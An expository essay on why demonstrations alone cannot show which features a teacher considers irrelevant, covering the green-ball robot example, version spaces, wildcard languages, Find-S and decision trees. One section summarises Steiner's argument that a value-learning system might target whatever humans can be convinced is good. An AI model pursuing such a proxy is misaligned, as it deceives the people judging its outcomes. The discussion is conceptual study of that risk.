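# Why demonstrations alone cannot show which features a person does not care about

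## What a single demonstration leaves open

In learning from demonstration, a branch of robotics, a person teaches a robot a task by demonstrating it instead of writing a program. The person may carry out the task while the robot watches, or steer the robot through it by remote control. The robot must then produce the same behaviour in similar but not identical situations, so it has to separate what the person cared about from what merely happened to be there. Billing and Hellström (2010), in *A Formalism for Learning from Demonstration*, list four problems that researchers in the field work on: what to imitate, how, when, and whom. "What to imitate" means deciding which aspects of a demonstration are relevant to the task. On this problem, they conclude that a learner in general cannot tell the correct interpretation from the others without further information.

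### The green ball

Bensch and Hellström describe a very simple case of the problem in *On Ambiguity in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2010). A robot is in a room with balls and cubes, each of them red, blue or green, and its camera lets it determine each object's position, shape and colour. The teacher wants the robot to collect the balls, whatever their colour, and uses a remote control to drive it to a green ball and make it grip the ball. The robot must then work out what to grip when it acts on its own.

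The act fits at least four readings.

| What the teacher may want | Objects that would do | Kinds of object, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| A green ball | Green balls | 1 |
| A ball of any colour | Red, blue and green balls | 3 |
| A green object of any type | Green balls and green cubes | 2 |
| Any object | Everything in the room | 6 |

The teacher means "a ball of any colour", but nothing in the robot's record favours that reading. If the robot settles on "a green ball", it will leave most of the balls on the floor. If it settles on "a green object", it will leave the same balls and also bring back green cubes. If it settles on "any object", it will bring back everything in the room.

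A *demonstration* is one instance of the wanted behaviour shown by a person, here the gripping of one green ball. A *feature* is one aspect of a situation that the learner can perceive. The objects in this room have two features, type and colour, and with two types and three colours there are six kinds of object. A *hypothesis* is one candidate for what the person wants, written as the set of instances that satisfy it. For example, "a ball of any colour" is the set containing the red ball, the blue ball and the green ball. A hypothesis is *consistent* with a demonstration if the set contains the demonstrated instance. All four hypotheses in the table are consistent with the gripping of a green ball, but "any cube" is not, so the robot can rule it out.

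This definition does not require a hypothesis to be sensible. The set containing only green balls and red cubes is also a hypothesis consistent with what the teacher did. Bensch and Hellström count every non-empty set of the six kinds of object, which gives 63 hypotheses.

This framework comes from concept learning, the part of machine learning in which a program works out the definition of a concept from labelled instances. A *positive example* is an instance labelled as belonging to the concept, and a *negative example* is one labelled as not belonging. A demonstration serves as a positive example. To give a negative example, the teacher would have to do something else, such as point at a green cube and say "not that one". Driving past a blue ball on the way to the green one is not by itself a negative example, since the green ball may just have been easier to reach.

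### Why a better camera would not help

In the example with the balls, even a person with perfect eyesight could not say for certain what the teacher wanted, because the act alone does not show the intention. Bensch and Hellström set aside several other problems that roboticists call "ambiguity". Poor colour perception can leave a robot unsure what the teacher gripped. An obstacle can block someone's view, so that demonstrations that differ for the teacher look the same to the robot. Several demonstrations can also conflict, and a common remedy is to collect more of them and have the robot find what they share. None of these problems arises in the example, where the robot has correctly identified what it gripped and there is only one demonstration.

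Billing and Hellström make the same point, considering only robots that the teacher controls directly in order to avoid other difficulties. Such a robot does not have to watch a human body or translate human movements into its own, and its record includes every motor command and sensor reading. In their example, the tip of a robot arm travels across a table and stops above a green cube. The teacher may want the robot to retrace the path or only to reach the end point. That end point could be a fixed position, a position relative to where the arm began, or the place above the cube. If the cube is the target, it is again unclear whether a cube of another colour would do, or a green object that is not a cube. Many demonstrations of the same behaviour would rule out some of these interpretations. But they add that the learner cannot list the possible interpretations until someone has specified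 which variables are relevant to the task. In the room with the balls, someone had already done much of this by describing each object by its type and colour.

Better sensing can solve the problem when a robot lacks a feature that the teacher cares about. Billing and Hellström imagine a robot that has learned to move to a door and now has to work in a hotel, where it must tell one door from another. If its sensors cannot do that, an engineer can add one that identifies doors, or let the robot use the turning of its wheels to work out where each door is. The ball-collecting robot has a different problem, because its extra feature is one that the teacher does not care about.

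Removing the robot's colour sensor would therefore help. The robot would still copy everything it perceived about the object, but it would perceive only "ball", so it would collect all the balls. According to Bensch and Hellström, this is roughly why the problem so seldom arises in practice: engineers tailor a robot's sensors to one task, so the robot never perceives the irrelevant features. This doesn't work for a robot meant to learn many tasks, since it will need colour for some of them. Every feature an engineer adds also makes the ambiguity worse. If the robot could also distinguish four sizes, there would be 24 kinds of object instead of six, and the number of hypotheses would rise from 63 to 16,777,215.

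### Grue and gavagai

Philosophers knew of this difficulty long before people began teaching robots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains Goodman's invented word "grue", which describes a thing that is green if first examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. The green emeralds examined so far support "all emeralds are grue" and "all emeralds are green" equally, but the two statements imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

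In an example from W. V. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960), a linguist in a wholly unfamiliar culture hears a speaker say "Gavagai" when a rabbit hops by (EBSCO, *Word and Object by Willard Van Orman Quine*). The linguist will guess that the word refers to rabbits. But *Gavagai again* (Williams, 2008) describes Quine's claim that one could equally take such a word to refer to brief temporal slices of rabbits, or to undetached rabbit parts, with no significant effect on which sentences are true.

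Quine went on to argue that there is no fact of the matter about which reading is right. The green ball is a milder case, since the teacher knows what the robot should collect and could say so. It is closer to Goodman's emeralds, where rival hypotheses fit all the evidence so far but make different predictions about things nobody has yet examined. Swoyer (2003) regards this kind of underdetermination as a general problem for inductive inference, from learning a first language to archaeology, and concludes that people need some way to restrict the hypotheses they consider.

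### From balls to human values

Some proposals for getting an AI system to act on human values work like the lesson with the green ball. Nobody knows how to write down what people value as program instructions, but people can recognise many cases in which things have gone well. The proposals are therefore to collect such cases, show them to the system and tell it to bring about more of the same.

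Charlie Steiner examined a proposal of this kind in a LessWrong post, *Can few-shot learning teach AI right from wrong?* (few-shot learning is learning from a handful of examples). *How to get value learning and reference wrong* (Steiner, 2019) revisits the design, which the researcher Abram Demski had called model-utility learning. One algorithm learns a model of the world from unlabelled data, along with rules for predicting what happens next in the model. A second algorithm uses some labelled examples of good behaviour to try to work out which sequences of states in the model are good. The system then follows whatever strategies lead to states it classifies as strongly good.

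Steiner objects that the concept people want to convey is a very small target, and that many other hypotheses fit the examples about as well. Suppose that people happen to be smiling in every example of a good outcome. Smiling then plays the same role as green in the room with the balls, and the examples do not show whether it is the point, part of the point or an accident. A wrong answer also matters more here than it does for the robot. The robot picks up whatever acceptable object it comes across, whereas this system looks for the strategies that its classifier rates most highly, and those may be far from anything in the examples, where the rival hypotheses give different answers.

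One rival explanation is a worse problem than a stray feature such as colour. Steiner argues that no explanation can sort the examples people supply better than "the things the humans would give as examples". It is in a sense the true explanation, and no label that people attach can contradict it. But people make mistakes. If they are trying to convey "strawberry" and a realistic plastic strawberry fools them, they would give it as an example even though it is not what they mean. *Communicating concepts in value learning* raises a similar worry, that learning from labelled data will produce "stuff that humans can be convinced is good". Steiner expected the problem to appear only once a system was very capable and working outside the conditions of its training. His argument is about an imagined design, and he did not test it on a real one.

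People do manage to point things out to one another. In Steiner's example, a visitor with broken Latin and some gestures could get an ancient Roman to pick out horses, although a computer program that recognises horses might have to be very large. The Roman already has the concept, so a small hint is enough. Teaching the same Roman to recognise potassium-40 would take much longer, even though potassium-40 is physically much simpler than a horse. This suggests giving the machine a stock of concepts in which those that are easy for people are also easy for the machine. Steiner thought this would help but would not be enough, because an unwanted hypothesis may still fit the examples better than the intended one.

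He had treated working out what someone is pointing at as a separate skill that could be added to a learner that lacked it. He later came to think this was a mistake, because the skill depends on a deep understanding of the person pointing. He also came to doubt that a person always intends one definite thing. What people judge to be good depends on context, as does what they call a heap.

The room with the balls differs in this respect, which makes it the easier case. The teacher there has a definite aim, the robot perceives everything relevant to it, and the demonstration is faultless. If demonstrations leave a question unanswered even under those conditions, there is little reason to expect them to answer it when the aim is unclear.

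### Two questions about one feature

Bensch and Hellström write that a robot cannot learn to ignore a feature, or certain values of it, from demonstrations alone if its hypotheses are unrestricted. In their example, a different teacher wants the robot to grip a green ball and nothing else. The robot can distinguish 100 colours, and demonstrations of the wanted behaviour will never remove the 99 incorrect ones from its hypotheses. But ruling out 99 colours would require close attention to colour, whereas ignoring colour means treating all 100 alike. Bensch and Hellström therefore conflate two questions that need separate answers.

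- *Can demonstrations show that a feature matters?* This teacher wants green balls only, and the robot has to learn to exclude the red ones.
- *Can demonstrations show that a feature does not matter?* This teacher wants balls of every colour, so colour is an *irrelevant feature*, one whose value makes no difference to what the person wants. The robot has to learn that it may ignore colour.

The teacher who wants balls of every colour can rule out "a green ball" by steering the robot to a red ball next. The teacher who wants only green balls cannot rule out "a ball of any colour" by gripping more green balls, because each one is consistent with both descriptions.

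Demonstrations that vary a feature do not always show that it is irrelevant. A red ball and a green ball together show that red and green are both acceptable. Whether they also show that the other 98 colours are acceptable depends on the *hypothesis space*, the set of hypotheses the learner can consider. If it includes "a ball that is red or green", the robot still has no grounds for picking up a blue one.

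## Step by step: what demonstrations remove and what survives

After the teacher steers the robot to a green ball and then to a red one, the robot can discard every hypothesis that excludes either ball. The number left depends on which hypotheses it started with. The room with the balls is small enough that we can count the hypotheses by hand, and the counts show which questions more demonstrations could answer.

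### Version spaces and candidate elimination

In the 1970s, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell developed a standard form of learning by discarding hypotheses. *Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) presented an algorithm that finds every rule consistent with a set of positive and negative examples, without having to undo earlier choices. Mitchell discussed its use in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy.

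The *version space* is the set of hypotheses consistent with every example the learner has seen. It starts as the whole hypothesis space, and each new example either shrinks it or leaves it unchanged. The learner never commits to one hypothesis, so it never has to retract one when a new example arrives.

Listing the hypotheses one by one soon becomes impractical. Mitchell's *candidate elimination* algorithm avoids this by using the fact that some hypotheses are more general than others. One hypothesis is *more general* than another if it accepts everything the other accepts and something else. "A ball of any colour" is more general than "a green ball". But "a ball of any colour" is neither more nor less general than "a green object of any type", since only the first accepts red balls and only the second accepts green cubes.

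The algorithm stores only the two edges of the version space. The *general boundary* holds the most general hypotheses that survive, and the *specific boundary* holds the most specific ones. The version space consists of every hypothesis that lies between the two, so the boundaries are enough to reconstruct it. If a hypothesis in the specific boundary rejects a positive example, the algorithm widens it just enough to accept the example. Negative examples narrow the general boundary. A learner that sees only demonstrations starts with "any object" as its general boundary, and positive examples leave that boundary unchanged (Williams, 2007, *Version Space Learning*).

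An example in *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, shows both effects. A program has to predict which articles a user will read from four yes-or-no features: whether the article is about crime, academic, local, or about music. Each hypothesis is a list of things an article must be or must not be. The user first reads an article that is about crime and music and is neither academic nor local. The specific boundary is then "only articles exactly like this one", while the general boundary is still "everything". The user then reads a second article that differs only in not being about music. The algorithm drops music from the specific boundary, and the textbook concludes that music cannot be relevant. The general boundary does not change, so the two positive examples give no evidence that any of the other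 three features matters.

### One list for each feature

Bensch and Hellström wanted to know how quickly demonstrations reduce ambiguity, which they measure by the number of hypotheses the robot still has. They designed an algorithm that makes this number easy to calculate, because the two boundaries do not give it directly.

The algorithm applies to hypotheses that name a set of acceptable values for each feature. For example, "a ball that is red or green" combines the set {ball} for type with the set {red, green} for colour. For each feature, the robot keeps a list of the value sets not yet ruled out. After each demonstration, it deletes from each list every set that does not contain the demonstrated value. The surviving hypotheses are all the ways of taking one set from each list, so their number is the product of the lists' lengths.

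We can treat the features separately in this way because a hypothesis accepts an object only if each of its value sets contains the object's value for that feature.

In the room with the balls, the teacher has the robot grip a green ball, then a red one, then a blue one. The lists change as follows.

| After | Sets left for type | Sets left for colour | Hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | ball; cube; either | red; blue; green; red or blue; red or green; blue or green; any | 3 × 7 = 21 |
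| Green ball | ball; either | green; red or green; blue or green; any | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Red ball | ball; either | red or green; any | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Blue ball | ball; either | any | 2 × 1 = 2 |

The engineer who writes the starting lists decides what the robot can consider. The lists in the table contain every possible set of values. A stricter choice is to allow only single values and the full set. In the resulting *wildcard language*, each feature is either fixed to one value or left free, written "?". Bensch and Hellström take the notation from Mitchell's 1982 article *Generalization as Search*. For example, "a ball of any colour" is (ball, ?) and "any object" is (?, ?). The type list now has three entries and the colour list has four, so there are 12 hypotheses, and the robot can no longer consider "a ball that is red or green".

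Even the longer lists leave out many of the 63 non-empty sets of objects. For example, they omit the hypothesis that accepts only green balls and red cubes, because any pair of value sets that covers both also covers red balls and green cubes. Using the algorithm on all 63 hypotheses requires treating "kind of object" as a single feature with six values.

### The same three balls in three hypothesis spaces

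The three hypothesis spaces respond differently to the same demonstrations.

| Hypotheses left after | Every non-empty set of objects | A set of values for each feature | Wildcard language |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 63 | 21 | 12 |
| Green ball | 32 | 8 | 4 |
| Red ball | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| Blue ball | 8 | 2 | 2 |

In the unrestricted space, each new kind of object demonstrated halves the number of hypotheses (only approximately at the first step, because 63 is odd). For any kind of object the robot has not yet gripped, such as a red cube, the surviving hypotheses come in pairs that are identical except that one includes the red cube and the other doesn't. Half of them therefore accept red cubes and half reject them, however many other objects the teacher demonstrates. Vidal, in *Unbiased Learner*, describes this as a vote that ties on every unseen example. The eight hypotheses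 left at the end all accept the three balls and differ in which of the three kinds of cube they add. Bensch and Hellström compare this to rote learning, because a demonstration has no effect on how the robot treats similar objects.

When hypotheses can allow a set of values for each feature, the robot ends with two hypotheses, "a ball of any colour" and "any object". With the wildcard language, it reaches the same two after only the green and red balls. The red ball rules out "green", which leaves only "?" for colour. Since "?" includes blue, the robot learns nothing new from the blue ball. Williams's slides contain a lattice of the same shape, with two sizes and three shapes in place of types and colours. It also shrinks from 12 hypotheses to four to two, not counting the hypothesis that accepts nothing.

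Counting hypotheses can exaggerate the difference between the spaces. Williams points out that a learner with several hypotheses left can still classify some objects. An object is wanted if it fits all the remaining hypotheses and unwanted if it fits none, but otherwise the learner cannot classify it. After one green ball, the robot cannot classify the other five kinds of object in any of the three spaces, whether 32, eight or four hypotheses remain. After the red ball, it cannot classify four kinds in the first two spaces and three in the wildcard language. After the blue ball, it cannot classify the three kinds of cube in any space. The wildcard language saved the teacher one demonstration, but it did not help the robot classify cubes.

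### Why "any object" always survives

More demonstrations would not have helped with the cubes either. Let T be the target, the set of objects the teacher wants, and let h be any hypothesis that includes all of T. Every demonstration shows an object in T, which is therefore also in h, so no demonstration can contradict h.

An *over-general hypothesis* accepts everything the person wants and also things the person does not want. By the proof, no demonstration removes such a hypothesis, no matter how many the teacher gives or how carefully the teacher chooses them. The most extreme case is "any object", which includes every possible target. It belongs to all three spaces in the table, so it survives in all three. By Williams's test, a robot that learns only from demonstrations can therefore never be certain that an object is unwanted, because at least one surviving hypothesis accepts it.

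The proof assumes that the teacher makes no mistakes. If someone teaching "a ball of any colour" grips a cube by accident, the robot permanently discards that correct hypothesis but keeps "any object", which still fits the demonstration.

Demonstrations can remove every other kind of wrong hypothesis, because each leaves out some object that the teacher wants, and the teacher can rule it out by gripping that object. Once the demonstrations have covered every wanted kind of object, the remaining hypotheses all include the whole target, and more demonstrations cannot remove any of them. For "a ball of any colour", the robot reaches this limit after the three balls, with eight, two and two hypotheses left in the three spaces. For a teacher who wants only green balls, it does so after one demonstration, with 32, eight and four left.

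When a hypothesis survives a demonstration, every more general hypothesis in the space survives with it. Bensch and Hellström write instead that the remaining hypotheses are more general than the ones removed, which is not quite right. Gripping a green ball removes "anything except a green ball", which accepts five of the six kinds of object, and keeps "a green ball", which accepts one.

### How many hypotheses the wildcard language keeps

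If every feature has at least two possible values, 2ᶜ hypotheses in the wildcard language survive, where c is the number of features that have stayed constant across all the demonstrations. The first demonstration cuts each feature's list to two entries, the value shown and "?". Both entries stay until a later demonstration shows a different value, which leaves only "?". Each constant feature therefore contributes a factor of two to the product, and each feature that has varied contributes a factor of one.

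*Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, a chapter of Mitchell's later textbook, has an example with more features. The learner must work out on which days Aldo enjoys his favourite water sport. Six features describe a day: sky, air temperature, humidity, wind, water temperature and forecast. Sky has three possible values and the others have two, so there are 96 kinds of day. The wildcard language has 972 hypotheses that accept at least one kind of day.

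Aldo enjoys a sunny, warm day with normal humidity, a strong wind, warm water and an unchanging forecast. That leaves 2⁶ = 64 hypotheses. He also enjoys a day that differs only in having high humidity, so five features have been constant and 32 hypotheses are left. A third enjoyable day has cool water and a changing forecast. The three features still constant are the sunny sky, the warm air and the strong wind, and eight hypotheses remain, one for each selection of those three as the conditions that Aldo cares about. He may insist on all of them or on none. (The chapter's data also include a cold, rainy day that Aldo does not enjoy, and this negative example would remove two of the eight.)

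The formula does not include the number of demonstrations, so a thousand demonstrations in which nothing varies leave as many hypotheses as one does. Each additional feature that stays constant doubles the number of hypotheses. A robot that records 20 features, none of which ever changes, has 2²⁰ (1,048,576) hypotheses left.

A feature may stay constant across demonstrations because the teacher wants a fixed value of it and every demonstration must show something the teacher wants, or only because the teacher did not happen to vary it. Aldo may need a strong wind, or the wind may simply have been strong on all three days. The learner's record is the same either way. The learner could rule out the need after seeing an enjoyable day with a weaker wind. But if Aldo does need a strong wind, every enjoyable day will have one, so seeing more of them cannot confirm the need.

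In the wildcard language, two demonstrations that differ in every irrelevant feature teach the robot as much as any number of demonstrations could, whether there are two such features or 200. But to choose those two, the teacher has to know which features the robot perceives, including ones that a person might never think to vary.

### Can a robot learn to ignore a feature?

Bensch and Hellström claim that a robot with unrestricted hypotheses cannot learn to ignore a feature. In their example, the teacher wants only green balls, and they are right that demonstrations cannot rule out the other 99 colours. There are 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 non-empty sets of colours. One green ball leaves the 2⁹⁹ sets that contain green, about 6 × 10²⁹, and further green balls eliminate none of these. The correct set, {green}, is one of those left, but each of the other colours belongs to half of them.

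The paper uses "ignore" both for leaving the red and blue balls on the floor and for picking up a ball whatever its colour, so it confuses excluding certain colours with disregarding colour. The example with 100 colours supports the claim only if "ignore" means leaving balls on the floor.

Demonstrations also fail to exclude the other colours in a restricted space. In the wildcard language, a green ball leaves two possibilities for colour, "green" and "?", instead of 2⁹⁹. The robot still cannot tell whether to take only green balls or balls of all 100 colours, and by the survival proof, no demonstration will settle this.

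For a teacher who wants balls of every colour, the results are quite different:

- *In the wildcard language*, two balls of different colours are enough. The robot can then ignore colour, even though it has never gripped a ball of the other 98 colours.
- *With any set of values for each feature*, each new colour halves the list, so 2⁹⁸ sets are left after two colours. The robot can be sure that colour is irrelevant only after it has gripped a ball of every colour.
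- *With every non-empty set of objects*, the robot also has to grip a ball of every colour, and what it learns applies only to balls. One of its remaining hypotheses is "any ball, and also red cubes", under which colour still matters for cubes. If the robot also perceives four sizes, it has to see every colour in every size.

So a robot can, in principle, learn to ignore a feature even in an unrestricted space if the feature has a limited number of values. But it has to see every case first, which leaves no unseen cases where it could apply what it learned. If its camera measures colour on a continuous scale, it can never see every case.

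If a space consists of one list of sets of values for each feature, demonstrations establish that a feature is irrelevant exactly when the full set of its values is the only set on its list that contains every value shown. This condition can fail because the feature never varied, so a set with a single value still fits. It can also fail because the list contains an intermediate set, such as "red or green", that covers every value shown but not every possible value.

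A list can contain some intermediate sets without containing all of them. Williams describes a language in which shape can be triangle, square, circle, polygon or "?", where "polygon" covers triangles and squares but not circles. Examples of a triangle and a circle show that shape is irrelevant, because only "?" covers both. Examples of a triangle and a square leave open whether shape matters, because "polygon" and "?" both cover them. Each pair contains two different shapes, so counting the values the learner has seen is not enough to tell whether shape is irrelevant.

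The quick result in the wildcard language also depends on the language being able to express the target. Suppose the teacher wants red balls and green balls but not blue ones. After one demonstration with a red ball and one with a green ball, the robot will conclude that colour is irrelevant and start collecting blue balls. Further demonstrations will not reveal the mistake, because the two remaining hypotheses, "a ball of any colour" and "any object", both include everything the teacher wants.

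### Twelve demonstrations with four features

Bensch and Hellström also ran a simulation with a larger set of objects. They added a size with four values and an unnamed feature with six to the existing type and colour, which makes 144 kinds of object. They gave the algorithm 12 fixed demonstrations and counted the hypotheses left after each one. They did this for the three hypothesis spaces already described and for a fourth in which every hypothesis accepts exactly one kind of object.

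The first column of figures below gives the reported starting sizes. The other two follow from the counting rules above, and the last column is for a teacher who wants any ball.

| Hypothesis space | At the start | After one demonstration | The best that demonstrations can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every non-empty set of objects | About 10⁴³ | About 10⁴³ | About 5 × 10²¹, after 72 demonstrations |
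| A set of values for each feature | 19,845 | 2,048 | 2, after at least 6 demonstrations |
| Wildcard language | 420 | 16 | 2, after at least 2 demonstrations |
| Exactly one kind of object | 144 | 1 | 0, after 2 different demonstrations |

In the unrestricted space, each demonstration in the simulation removed almost exactly half of the hypotheses. Twelve demonstrations therefore remove more than 99.9 per cent of them but leave around 5 × 10³⁹. The number of hypotheses fell faster in the restricted spaces, though the rate varied from one demonstration to the next. Bensch and Hellström attribute the faster fall to generalisation, because a demonstration in those spaces also gives information about objects that resemble the one shown. The formula for the wildcard language explains the uneven rate, since a demonstration in that language removes hypotheses only if it varies a feature that had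 been constant until then.

The simulation only counted surviving hypotheses. It did not have a robot grip anything or test whether those hypotheses would lead to the right behaviour. It used a single fixed sequence of 12 demonstrations, and a different sequence could have produced a quite different curve in the restricted spaces.

The fourth space shows why a low count can be misleading. Bensch and Hellström would like the number of hypotheses to fall to one, since the robot then has no doubt about what the teacher wants. In this space, the number falls to one after a single demonstration, but the remaining hypothesis describes exactly the object the robot has just gripped, which is wrong if the teacher would accept any ball.

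A second demonstration could at least expose the error. If it shows a different kind of object, it contradicts the one remaining hypothesis and leaves the robot with none. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* explains that, if the examples contain no mistakes, an empty version space means the target was never in the hypothesis space. The 12 demonstrations in the simulation must all have been different, because a repeated one would not have halved the unrestricted space, so the second would have emptied the fourth space. A robot using the wildcard language gets no such warning about the blue balls, because its wrong hypothesis is too broad for any demonstration to contradict.

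## Built-in assumptions: limited languages, cautious guesses and simplicity

After gripping a green ball and a red one, a robot that uses the wildcard language has two hypotheses left, "a ball of any colour" and "any object". More examples with balls cannot show whether it should also pick up a blue cube. To decide, it needs a further rule for choosing among hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well.

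In machine learning, such a rule is called a *bias*, a neutral term. Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents distinguishes two kinds. A *language bias* leaves some hypotheses out of the hypothesis space, so no evidence can lead the learner to them. A *preference bias* keeps every hypothesis available but ranks them, and the learner acts on the highest-ranked one that fits the examples. According to the textbook, a learner with neither bias cannot generalise. Both kinds come from outside the demonstrations, so a robot that ignores colour because of a bias is relying on an engineer's assumption about colour or about teachers.

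### What a limited language costs

The wildcard language is a language bias. It leaves out some hypotheses, which lets the robot ignore colour after seeing only two balls of different colours.

Bensch and Hellström note that their language cannot express "a blue or green ball" or "a blue cube or a red ball". A language with a set of values for each feature can express the first but not the second. They describe these limitations as a trade-off for a smaller hypothesis space and an easier learning problem.

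The effect of this limit depends on what the teacher wants. A robot taught to collect balls of only two colours will also collect those of the third. The result is worse if the teacher wants blue cubes and red balls. These differ in both colour and type, so both features become "?", and the robot collects all six kinds of object instead of two. If the language allowed a set of values for each feature, the narrowest remaining hypothesis would be "a red or blue object of any type", which still accepts two unwanted kinds.

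Negative examples can show that a language is too small. In the textbook's example, a program predicts which articles a user will read. After five examples, three read and two skipped, it can classify 12 of the 16 possible kinds of article, including seven that were not among the examples, because every hypothesis is a list of conditions that must all hold. For example, it predicts that the user will skip any article that is not about crime. If the user then reads a music article that is not about crime, no hypothesis remains, which is evidence that the program's language cannot express the user's taste.

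The three articles that the user read would not have been enough for this. From those alone, the program could classify only four kinds of article, and it would predict that the user will read all four. It could also never run out of hypotheses, because "the user reads everything" fits whatever the user reads next.

An engineer can also settle the question about the blue cube by restricting the language. Deleting "either" from the robot's list for type rules out "any object", so after the green and red balls only "a ball of any colour" is left. But the engineer has then assumed that type always matters, and another teacher could not teach this robot to collect green objects of any type.

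### The most specific guess

A robot can keep the wildcard language and add a preference for caution. It then acts on the *most specific hypothesis*, the smallest one that accepts every demonstration seen. In this procedure, which Mitchell called Find-S, the robot copies the first demonstration and replaces any value that later changes with "?". This amounts to keeping only the specific boundary from candidate elimination. After a green ball and a red ball, the robot guesses "a ball of any colour", so it leaves the blue cube alone. From the three days on which Aldo enjoyed his water sport, it would conclude that he needs sun, warm air and a strong wind.

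If the wildcard language can express the target, this guess never accepts anything the teacher does not want. The target fixes some features and leaves the others free. Every demonstration shows something the teacher wants, so they all have the same value for each feature the target fixes. The robot frees a feature only when two demonstrations differ in it, so it never frees a feature that the target fixes. Its guess therefore includes all of the target's conditions, and possibly others.

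So the robot can only make the mistake of rejecting something the teacher wants, and further demonstrations can correct this. A teacher who sees the robot drive past a blue ball can steer it to that ball, and the robot will drop the condition that excluded the ball.

The guarantee depends on the language and on a careful teacher. The guess accepts too much if the teacher wants balls of only two colours, or grips a cube by accident while teaching "a ball of any colour". In the unrestricted space, the guess never accepts too much, but it no longer generalises because, as the textbook points out, the most specific hypothesis treats every unseen example as negative. The robot would grip only the kinds of object it has already gripped. The robot therefore needs the limited language to generalise, since the preference only makes its guesses cautious.

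### How long coincidences last

The most specific guess can be too narrow because it includes every coincidence as a requirement. If all the balls in the demonstrations happened to lie near a wall, the robot will collect only balls near walls. This problem is less serious if coincidences disappear quickly as demonstrations are added.

Suppose the robot perceives 1,000 irrelevant features, each with two equally likely values that vary at random and independently of one another. A given feature has the same value in all *n* demonstrations with probability 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, or 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. On average, 1,000/2ⁿ⁻¹ features are still constant, and the robot treats each as a requirement. After 11 demonstrations, this is 1,000/1,024, or about one. A feature makes the robot refuse the next object the person wants only if it has been constant so far and then changes, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. The probability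 that no feature does this is (1 − 1/2ⁿ)¹⁰⁰⁰.

| Demonstrations | Irrelevant features still constant, on average | Chance that the robot accepts the next wanted object |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62.5 | Almost zero |
| 8 | 7.8 | 2 per cent |
| 11 | 1.0 | 61 per cent |
| 15 | 0.06 | 97 per cent |
| 21 | 0.001 | More than 99.9 per cent |

The robot is useless after five demonstrations and reliable after 15. Each demonstration halves the number of coincidences, so a robot with a million irrelevant features would need only about ten more demonstrations than one with 1,000. Having many features is therefore not much of an obstacle if they all vary freely.

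Features that seldom vary are a bigger problem. Suppose 95 per cent of the balls in a room are green and the teacher picks balls at random. The chance that 20 demonstrations all use green balls is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent. The teacher would need 59 demonstrations to bring that chance below 5 per cent. If the lighting in the room never changes, no number of demonstrations there will show that lighting is irrelevant.

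As long as the robot stays in that room, requiring green causes few errors, because only one ball in 20 is another colour. The same mistake would be serious in a room where most of the balls are red. Learning theory provides guarantees for the most specific guess, but they apply only to new objects from the same source as the demonstrations.

### Does the simplest hypothesis do better?

Bensch and Hellström end their paper with some other suggestions, which they did not test. One is Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For the teacher who wants only green balls, they suggest the robot would keep "a green ball" and reject more complicated hypotheses, such as "a ball that is red, green, blue or purple".

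This works if a simple hypothesis is one that lists few values, since "a green ball" lists one colour and the rival lists four. But a robot that always prefers the shortest lists of values is again making the most specific guess, so preferring simplicity has added nothing.

In the wildcard language, counting constraints is at least as natural. "A green ball" has two, "a ball of any colour" has one, and "any object" has none. "Any object" is therefore the simplest hypothesis, and it fits every possible demonstration. A robot that chooses the hypothesis with the fewest constraints will collect everything in the room, however many green balls the teacher has it grip. The two ways of counting lead to opposite extremes, so the advice to choose the simplest hypothesis is useless without a specified measure of simplicity. Goodman's "grue" raises a similar difficulty because it is a single word but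 has a long definition in terms of green and blue.

Counting constraints could still work with an extra assumption, for instance that a teacher gives a demonstration only if at least one feature matters. This rules out "any object". After one green ball, "a ball of any colour" and "a green object of any type" tie for simplest, with one constraint each. If the teacher wants balls of every colour, showing a red ball breaks the tie and the robot reaches the right answer. But the assumption does not help the teacher in Bensch and Hellström's example. However many green balls that teacher shows, the same two hypotheses remain tied, and both are simpler than the correct one. Negative examples, such as a red ball and a green cube, would rule out both.

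### Decision trees without a second class

Bensch and Hellström also suggest replacing elimination with a *decision tree*, a series of questions about features that leads to a classification. They expect that such a tree could reject the other 99 colours if all or most of the demonstrations involved green objects. It could also leave out irrelevant features such as size and temperature.

A standard learning algorithm builds a decision tree from the top. Starting with all the examples, it chooses the question that best separates the wanted ones from the unwanted ones. It then repeats this within each resulting group until all the examples in a group have the same label. If the robot has only demonstrations, every example is already labelled "wanted", so the algorithm stops before adding any questions. The resulting tree is a single leaf that classifies every object as wanted. Even after a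 thousand green balls in a row, the tree would not include a question about colour, because there are no unwanted examples to separate them from. The usual preference for smaller trees does not help either, because a single leaf is already the smallest possible tree.

The algorithm lacks a second class, which the robot could create by assuming that any object the teacher passed over is unwanted. Suppose the room contains one object of each kind and the teacher wants only green balls. The green ball is wanted and the other five objects are unwanted, so a fully grown tree will accept only green balls and, in this case, work as Bensch and Hellström hoped.

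The assumption is less reliable when the teacher wants balls of every colour and has so far gripped only the green one and the red one. The robot then labels the blue ball as unwanted, along with the three cubes. The best first split is by type, because it puts all the cubes in one group. The other group has two balls labelled wanted and one labelled unwanted. If the algorithm stops there and goes with the majority, the robot will collect all the balls. If it continues until every group has a single label, it will split the balls by colour and the robot will reject blue ones, although the teacher had just not got round to the blue ball. To decide where to stop, someone has to judge how many of the objects left on the floor the teacher may want.

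### Comparing a demonstration with its background

Bensch and Hellström also proposed using a *semantic network*, a set of concepts joined by links, to store knowledge about which features and values are likely to matter. Hellström and others at Umeå University in Sweden later built robots that learn with such networks. *Learning High-Level Behaviors from Demonstration through Semantic Networks* (Fonooni, Hellström and Janlert, 2012) describes one that learned to push an object to a storage room.

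The robot reads radio tags on the objects around it, and each tag activates the matching concepts in the network. For example, the tag on a red ball activates "red" and "ball". Activation also spreads along the links to related concepts, such as "colour" and "movable object". The designers supply the concepts and links beforehand.

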